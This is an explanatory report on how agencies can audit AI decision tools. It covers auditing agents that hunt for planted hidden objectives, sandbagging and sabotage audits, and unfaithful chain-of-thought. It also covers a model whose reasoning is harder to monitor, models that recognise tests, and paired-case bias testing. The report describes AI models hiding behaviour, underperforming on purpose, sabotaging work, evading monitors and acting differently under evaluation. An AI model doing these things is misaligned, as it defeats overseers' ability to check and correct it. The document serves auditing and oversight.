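| Chat, plus a helper model that supplies the opening words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
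| Chat, plus a tool that shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scoring is generous. An agency that commissioned such an audit would receive ten suspicions, and the audit would count as a success if just one was correct.

Some behaviours were far easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely discovered that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and behaved normally with everyone else. This second kind of behaviour matters most to a public body, because a tool that treats one group differently looks sound to anyone testing it with cases from other groups. When the agent could have the target model write the user's side of a conversation, the target produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the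 favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### What access to the inside adds

Most operators can submit cases and read the results, but cannot obtain a model's weights or training data. The experiments give conflicting results on how much this limits their ability to audit the model.

In *AuditBench*, the three best sets of tools did not use the model's internals. On the models where internal tools helped most, they raised the average success rate only from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the strongest training against disclosure, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The agent found one planted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks internal activity down into features people can label), and in 15 with the helper that supplied opening words.

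The auditor was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often ignored useful tools, followed false leads from noisy ones, or saw relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One noisy tool, the adjustment towards honesty, often made the model admit to faults it did not have. Better auditors may therefore get more out of internal access than this agent did.

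Anthropic got a different result with the model that Marks and colleagues had trained, where interpretability tools and searches of the training data mattered most to the agent's success. In one successful run, the agent used an interpretability tool, came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because none of the *AuditBench* tools searched training data. An agency negotiating with a vendor might gain more from seeing the training data than from receiving the weights, though this inference compares results from two different sets of models.

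Some operators have less access to a model than an auditor who can query it. The best *AuditBench* methods require control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate speakers. A commercial product may accept a case file and return a category, which gives its buyer fewer ways to probe the model than ordinary chat would.

Researchers are also testing methods that require training the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a brief extra round of training on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know what triggered them. Nobody has yet established how the method compares with other auditing methods.

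### Auditing a scoring model through queries

A benefits agency is more likely to have a conventional scoring model than a language model with a secret goal. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to that situation. Liu and Yang used records from a stroke trial with 19,435 patients to build eight models that predicted death or dependency, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular subgroup. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

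Operators of a flagging tool need to know about this sort of flaw because it changes whom the model treats as high-risk, even though it is not a goal. The flaws were large enough to lower a correct prediction of 50 per cent to about 27 per cent for a patient in the affected subgroup.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. Its instructions were to explain the model and list its problems, and they did not mention a planted flaw. It audited each of the 24 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96 per cent. The three audits of each model always agreed, so all three misses were on the same model. Repeating the audit with the same auditor would not have caught that flaw, and the results are closer to 24 independent trials than 72. Liu and Yang's confidence interval, which allows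 for this, runs from 80 to 99 per cent.

A simple script written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. An agency that can specify the flaw it fears, such as inflated scores for claimants with translated documents, may not need a language model to search for it.

The language model reported many things besides the planted flaws. It made 1,089 reports that a program could check, about 11 per audit, and 60 per cent of them failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. They had expected no more than 10 per cent to fail. When they looked again, they found that most of the failures described real jumps in the predictions that were too small to meet the standard, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something they did not find in the model. An agency can filter the reports by testing each one on the tool itself, which takes only a few more queries.

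Access to the weights made almost no difference to how well the auditor did its task, which was to write a simpler formula that imitated each model. Liu and Yang scored the imitations with R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. For two neural networks, the average was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 through queries alone. This is unsurprising when a model always gives the same case the same score, because the auditor can ask for as many predictions as it likes. But each answer was a precise number, and an agency that sees only whether the tool flagged a case learns much less from each query.

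Even an accurate description of a model can be unreliable evidence about the people it scores. Of the 601 unexpected relationships the auditor listed in the eight clean models, only 11 per cent held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

### How often auditors accuse a sound model

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the success rates cannot show how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none. An agency choosing between products needs to know that false-positive rate, because an auditor that flagged every model would catch all the bad ones but give the agency no basis for choosing.

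*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. The auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test. They classified one model correctly, missed one that was sandbagging, and accused all three innocent models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they found the one they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. A separate team had designed the models to mislead them. With one team of auditors and so few models, the result cannot give a general error rate.

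Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, obtained the opposite result. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. One experienced researcher, working with an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

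The agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and in its notes on individual transcripts it almost always identified the sabotage when it occurred. That evidence was lost when the agent combined the notes into averages and an overall report, because the harmless models also misbehaved occasionally. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. An agency that looks only at a tool's average results could similarly overlook the few cases that reveal the tool's values.

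The two experiments differ in several ways, most obviously in that Taylor and colleagues' auditors faced models built to defeat them. An operator does not know in advance whether it faces such a model.

### The model's own explanation

A language model can give reasons for a flag, and an operator may be tempted to assume those reasons show how the model made its decision. Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

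Researchers can measure faithfulness by asking a model the same question twice and adding a misleading hint the second time. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. This is a paired-case test, in which researchers submit the same case twice with one detail changed. That detail could also be a job applicant's race or sex.

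Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models built to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

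Young then tested 12 models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 69.7 per cent of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. His figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies and that he counted acknowledgments more liberally. When he classified the same cases by a second method, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent. A faithfulness rate therefore depends a good deal on the hints and on how acknowledgments are classified, so an agency can't assume that a published rate applies to its own tool.

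How often the model's reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. It mentioned a stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer in 35.5 per cent. The nearest equivalents in a benefits file are a caseworker's note of suspicion and a previous decision on the same claim, which resemble the two hints mentioned least often. Exam questions are very different from benefit claims, so this resemblance is only a reason to run the test on real files.

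Operators who see only the final answer are more likely to miss a hint's influence. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither, so anyone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of 819 answers. The figures are approximate because some words on the list, such as "source" and "evaluation", can appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons.

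An invented example shows what silence in an explanation is worth. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a caseworker's note swayed a particular flag. It reads the full reasoning and finds no mention of the note. If the reasoning mentions such influences 70 per cent of the time, and never mentions one that had no effect, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

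or about 7 per cent. If the agency has only the final answer, which mentions them a third of the time, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. The explanation counts for something in both cases, but neither result rules out the note's influence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions with no planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with different reasoning for each. Models that reason at length did better overall but were still not entirely faithful.

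Operators also cannot assume that newer models' reasoning will be easier to monitor. In its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. It also reported that Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. However, if those flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concluded that auditors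 need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that tests can mislead if a system responds to signs of being tested. Researchers have since measured how well current models detect those signs. They often report the result as an AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

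Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older ones. Needham and colleagues had earlier found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools.

Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. They also found that 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts came from which model had written them, which is irrelevant to whether they were tests.

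Some models also remark on the test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The absence of remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test, because models that don't write out their reasoning make them less than 1 per cent of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model.

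A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken a clean result. Suppose a tool passes 1,000 tests without a failure, so the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that it recognises 80 per cent of the tests (an invented figure) and never fails on those. Only the other 200 tests could have revealed a problem, so the bound for cases it does not recognise as tests is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent.

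The correction is needed only if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do. But Li and colleagues point to several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and safety-relevant behaviour changed. At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

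These studies used chats, coding sessions and benchmark questions rather than benefit claims. A tool that receives thousands of near-identical forms may have few cues for telling a test from a real claim, particularly if the agency draws its test cases from files the tool has already processed.

### Whether results for planted objectives carry over

Operators are mainly concerned with values that nobody planted. These could be easier or harder to find than the ones planted in the experiments, and there are reasons to expect either.

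A planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of it, whereas a behaviour that emerged gradually could be more diffuse. Auditors in these experiments also know that there may be something to find, and they have some idea of what it might be. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, the sabotage extended to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it.

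On the other hand, experimenters often deliberately make their targets hard to catch. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than ones that come to do so by accident. Directly trained models never need to reason their way to underperforming, and that reasoning might show in a model's chain of thought. They add that a model that does reason this way could also be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods. For most flagging tools the accidental case is the relevant one, since a vendor has little reason to train a benefits model to deceive auditors. The more likely faults are a bad proxy target or skewed records, which Liu and Yang's planted flaws resemble more closely than a secret loyalty does.

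The *AuditBench* results suggest that an auditor's success depends heavily on how a behaviour arose. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in four ways. The agent's average success rate across all its tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. If the method of planting alone can more than halve the success rate, nobody can say what the rate would be for a behaviour that arose unplanned.

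An agency with a scoring model can at least test how well its own auditors detect distortions. Following Liu and Yang's design, it could make several copies of the model, add a known distortion to some of them, such as higher scores for households with irregular wages, and give them all to the auditors without saying which ones it had altered. The auditors' answers would show how large a distortion must be for them to find it in that particular model, and how often they report one in an unaltered copy.

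## Experiments that change one detail about the person being judged

An agency that suspects that its tool treats one group differently can give it the same case twice, changing only a detail such as the applicant's name. Researchers used the same kind of paired-case test with misleading hints. If the two decisions differ, either the changed detail or chance caused the difference.

Social scientists developed the method to study employers, whose reasons outsiders can't see either. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) cites work of this kind from as early as 1970. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, some under names common among white Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names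 received 50 per cent more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap within employers of 1.6 percentage points, based on about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

Researchers testing a language model can give it two identical CVs thousands of times, whereas a field experimenter who sent an employer even one such pair would arouse suspicion.

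### How to run the test and read the result

The test has five steps:

1. Choose the detail to change and a way to signal it, such as a name or a graduation date.
2. Take a sample of realistic files and make two copies of each that differ only in that detail.
3. Submit every copy separately, with the instructions the tool receives in daily use.
4. Count the pairs in which the tool accepted only the first copy, and those in which it accepted only the second.
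5. Check whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose an employer runs 2,000 pairs through the tool. It accepts 140 applicants only under the first name and 80 only under the second. The other 1,780 pairs get the same decision twice, so they add equally to both acceptance rates. The gap between the rates is therefore (140 − 80) / 2,000, or 3 percentage points.

If the name had no effect, each of the 220 split pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

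(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 220 ≈ 16.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 16.4 or more less than once in 10,000 tests, so the employer can be confident that the name affected the decisions.

With 200 pairs and the same rates, the counts would be 14 and 8, and the statistic would be 6² / 22, or about 1.6. The bias is just as large, but the result could easily be due to chance. A test of this size would detect such a bias only about a quarter of the time, and the employer would need roughly 960 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A vendor's statement that it found "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the vendor also reports the number of pairs.

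A language model can answer the same file differently on two occasions. This random variation creates split pairs in both directions and makes a real bias harder to detect. The employer can measure the variation by submitting some files twice unchanged. An even split can also hide a bias. If the tool favoured the first name for nursing jobs and the second for engineering jobs, there might be 110 split pairs in each direction, and the statistic would be zero even though changing the name had changed the result in many of those cases.

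### Why simple tests can miss a bias

Tamkin and colleagues ran an early large test of this kind on a language model. They had a model write 70 descriptions of decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant welfare benefits. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 questions for Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Compared with a 60-year-old white man, the model was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to favour people older than 60. When they used names to indicate race and gender instead of stating them, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

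Adding a sentence or two to the prompt removed most of the difference. The most effective additions stated that discrimination was illegal or instructed the model to ignore the demographic details. They reduced the average effect to about 0.15 on a log-odds scale, enough to move a 50 per cent chance of a "yes" to about 54 per cent. The decisions otherwise stayed close to the originals, with a correlation of about 0.92. But Tamkin and colleagues used paragraph-long descriptions, and they warned that longer documents such as CVs might give different results.

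Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model's bias can depend heavily on the details in the prompt. They gave models real IT CVs with the names changed, and included instructions against bias in every prompt. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

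Three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read Meta's description and answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model in that last condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it.

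A result that shows no bias therefore applies to a model together with the instructions used in the test. An agency short of reviewers might tell its tool to pass on only the most suspicious tenth of cases, a rule much like the one that brought the bias back. The agency would need to repeat the test after that change.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. By the rule of three, the true rate of such mentions in similar cases is probably below 5 per cent. By contrast, the models Young tested mentioned about 70 per cent of the hints that influenced their answers to exam questions. Karvonen and Marks suggest that such differences arise because a model may need its reasoning to solve a hard problem but can easily write a plausible justification for accepting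 or rejecting a CV.

### Removing the information inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change what the model could use. They recorded its average internal activity on texts about Black people and on texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u in the model's internal activity that tracked race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a CV, they replaced its activity v with

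v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activity lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every applicant's activity along the direction to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black or a mostly white university. Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios, so the success on real CVs suggests that the directions capture something fairly general about how the models represent race and gender. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

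The edit requires access to the model's internal activity, so they could apply it only to open models. An agency that rents a commercial model can't make the edit itself, but it could ask the vendor to. It would still need paired-case tests to check that the edit had worked.

### Tests on newer models

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, the same 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names (McNemar statistic about 186). Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, but GPT-5.4-mini, released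 in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers adjust models after initial training. The evidence for a change between generations is thin, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and Claude 2.0, also released that year, already favoured women and people who were not white. Gao and colleagues also used a simple prompt that asked for a single word and didn't describe the company's culture, so GPT-5.4-mini's clean result might not hold under the conditions that Karvonen and Marks created.

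A model can also be even-handed on race and gender and still treat people differently by age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied the race, gender and age of one candidate. Compared with their base versions, from before the developers adjusted them, the models were 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. In one model family, Bone and colleagues traced the shift to the stage where developers train the model on example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in matching candidates' skills to jobs, so a developer couldn't simply skip it.

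The adjusted models also agreed with one another much more. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, ranging from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. Human employers' biases vary a good deal from firm to firm, so an applicant whom one firm rejects unfairly may do better at the next. If many firms use similar models, the applicant may face the same bias at each of them. A firm that tests only its own tool wouldn't discover that other firms' tools share its bias.

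In all these tests, somebody had to think of the detail to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated that choice. A language model read 30 sample cases and proposed details that might influence a decision, and another model wrote versions of each file with and without them. The researchers ran McNemar's test on each detail and kept those that the tested model rarely cited in its reasoning. Testing 100 irrelevant details at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about five false positives, so they made the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of details.

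They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. When they changed one sentence about an applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed. The search also found effects that earlier researchers had not tested by hand. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone, and 4.8 points more often when it suggested the applicant had good English. A benefits agency might not think to test for these effects, though they could affect many claimants who write in a second language.

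About a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues reported had confidence intervals that included zero, so an agency should retest such findings on new files before acting on them. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave others to judge whether a shift is unfair.

### Asking a model what it values

A paired-case test covers one detail in one task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' values more generally. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had them choose between the two by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

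They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts a distance into a probability under the bell curve. For example, if the averages differ by 0.6 and the square root is also 0.6, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better these numbers predict the choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are. Larger models were more coherent, and the largest had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1 per cent of the triples tested.

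Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

Critics doubt that such answers are stable enough to count as values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) examined surveys that place language models among human cultures and found that the results changed considerably with the format of the questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared 12 models on a values survey and found that measurement noise was larger than the differences between models in 42 per cent of the usable combinations of model and question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models make numerical judgments about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single set of utilities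 fitted the answers. Those judgments did not concern the models' own preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such instability by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the questions and changing the option labels. The utilities of the two GPT-4o models they tested stayed highly correlated. This is reasonable evidence that the answers are not mostly noise, but weaker support for the exchange rates between lives, which depend on small differences.

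Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of saving N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5 for two countries and b differs by 1.15. The exchange rate between lives in the two countries is then e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10 to 1. If a new wording halved the difference in b, the rate would drop to about 3 to 1, while the correlation between utilities under the two wordings, measured across hundreds of outcomes, would hardly change.

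Stable answers may also have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling it that a win would bring about an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply telling the models to try hard raised the quality in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations, so the judges could recognise better work.

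A preference can show in ways other than the quality of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' donation advice and refusals did match their stated preferences. Giving donation advice is closer to what a flagging tool does than writing competition essays. Still, an agency that wants to know whether its tool favours one nationality would learn more by changing the nationality on its own files than by asking the model to trade some lives against others.

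### Correlated details and the choice of criterion

A paired-case test can show that the changed detail affected decisions on files like those tested, under the same instructions. But the detail may suggest several things. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and an alumni group can suggest a university's prestige.

The test misses unequal treatment that works through other details. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, notes that a hiring model can discriminate without information about race or disability, because postcodes, gaps in employment and patterns of language can stand in for them. Suppose a tool flags every claimant with a gap in employment, and 300 of 1,000 claimants in one group have such gaps, compared with 100 of 1,000 in another. The tool flags the first group three times as often, but swapping names between the groups would not change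 any decision, and a scoring model with no field for names would pass a name test automatically.

The agency could vary the employment gap instead, and the test would confirm that the tool relies on it. Whether the tool should rely on it depends on how well gaps predict real errors and on what the agency thinks is fair to claimants. O'Sullivan argues that a system can treat racial groups equally by the usual statistical measures and still do harm, if the policy behind it is to put poor families under surveillance. The test also doesn't compare decisions with the right answer, so it would miss a tool that wrongly refused every applicant, because that tool would never produce a split pair.

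## Comparing AI with human coders in programme evaluation

A paired-case test doesn't show which of two decisions was right. Programme evaluators, who assess whether a policy or project worked and was worth having, can often compare a tool's decisions with those of human coders. People have long coded interviews by hand, so an evaluator can give trained coders some of the interviews the tool coded and see where their decisions differ from the tool's.

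### How evaluators use AI

Evaluators use predictive models to estimate outcomes, such as which pupils will drop out of school, and language models to summarise reports, draft text and code interviews. Jacob (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, reports that the World Bank and the US Agency for International Development were among the first to encourage these uses, and that start-ups now sell products for narrow tasks such as transcription and qualitative analysis. He also warns that some evaluators use AI without telling their clients or colleagues, sometimes out of embarrassment. Clients who don't know that AI coded the interviews can't ask how the coding was checked.

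To have a model code interviews, an evaluator writes a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. The model receives the codebook with a passage from an interview and returns a category. The evaluator then counts how often each category occurs to produce a finding, for example that 22 per cent of participants described an unfavourable result.

Models code qualitative data better when people have already defined the categories. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, cite a study of medical-education transcripts by Jennings and colleagues. GPT-4o agreed with the human coders 96 per cent of the time on average when it applied a codebook that people had written. When GPT-4 devised its own codes, only 31 per cent matched the human ones, and the researchers judged 42 per cent to be unreasonable.

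### Who sets the standard for an unfavourable result

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped to shape evaluation as a discipline, described its reasoning in *The Logic of Evaluation* (1981). An evaluator who follows his account takes four steps:

1. Choose the criteria, meaning the respects in which a programme should do well.
2. Set a standard for each criterion, meaning the level that counts as good enough.
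3. Measure how the programme performed and compare the results with the standards.
4. Combine the comparisons into an overall judgement, which Scriven called synthesis.

Jacob gives the example of an algorithm that judges a job programme only by how many participants are in work after six months. It could miss important effects on their well-being or sense of autonomy. Six-month employment is a proxy target that someone chose. Jacob adds that developers often choose a model's variables without consulting evaluators or the people who run the programme, and the software then applies those variables to every case the same way.

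The later steps leave as much room for choice. Suppose 54 per cent of participants are in work after six months. That result is unfavourable against a standard of 60 per cent but favourable against one of 50. If only 40 per cent of similar people found work without the programme, an evaluator might call the same 54 per cent a clear success. If participants also report worse health, someone has to decide how much that counts against the jobs.

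An evaluator who tells a language model to "mark the unfavourable results" has given it neither criteria nor standards, so the model's own tendencies determine what it marks. The standard matters just as much for single interviews. For example, a woman might find a job through the programme but earn less than she did in the job she lost. A coder who compares her new job with unemployment will mark the result as favourable, while one who compares it with her old job will mark it as unfavourable.

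The evaluator can check whether a model follows a written standard with a paired-case test that varies the standard. They submit the same report, which shows 54 per cent employment, once with instructions that require 50 per cent and once with instructions that require 60. If the model marks the result as unfavourable both times, it isn't applying the standard it received. Passing this test would not show that the model can apply a vaguer standard, such as "meaningfully better off". To check that, the evaluator needs to know how careful people would code the same interviews.

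### A test on interviews with refugees

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compared AI with human coders on 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Chhabra and Rao work at the World Bank, which helped fund the project. Interviewers asked parents what they hoped for their eldest child and what they could do to fulfil those hopes. Trained sociologists read 789 of the interviews and coded each question-and-answer pair separately. Some codes covered specific ambitions, such as the child becoming a doctor, and others covered less tangible hopes, such as the child living with dignity.

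Ashwin and colleagues then had three language models apply 19 of the codes to machine translations of the interviews. The models were the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each code, they gave the models detailed instructions and four worked examples with reasoning. They compared the results with those of iQual, a method they had developed with others that uses the sociologists' coding to train a separate small model for each code. They tested every method on 200 interviews not used to train iQual.

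| Method | Average F1 score | Share of codes correct |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.542 | 96.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.414 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 | 0.290 | 85.4% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.274 | 85.1% |

The two measures look very different because most codes applied to few answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers express a religious hope. A tool finds 40 of them and wrongly marks 80 others. It classifies 910 answers correctly, or 91 per cent, but a tool that marked nothing would classify 950 correctly. The F1 score leaves out the answers that the tool correctly left unmarked. It combines the share of the tool's marks that are right (40 of 120) with the share of real cases that it finds (40 of 50), which gives 0.47 here. To interpret a claim that a tool is "91 per cent accurate", an evaluator therefore needs to know how often the code applies.

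All three language models applied most codes too often, and the excess varied by code. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones. In ChatGPT's coding, the ratio was about 3. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT would have concluded that these parents' hopes were much more secular than the sociologists thought.

The errors also depended on who was speaking. Random errors in a large sample mostly make comparisons between groups less precise, but errors that affect one group more can create a false difference. Ashwin and colleagues tested whether family characteristics, such as refugee status, education, income and experience of trauma, predicted each method's errors. These characteristics predicted the language models' errors for many of the 19 codes and iQual's errors for one, which is about what chance would produce.

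One of the codes marked low ambitions for a child's education. The sociologists' coding showed that refugees expressed such ambitions significantly more often than hosts, with no significant difference between parents of boys and parents of girls. In ChatGPT's coding, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents whose eldest child was a boy appeared to have significantly lower ambitions. An aid agency could have designed an education programme around a pattern that ChatGPT's coding had introduced.

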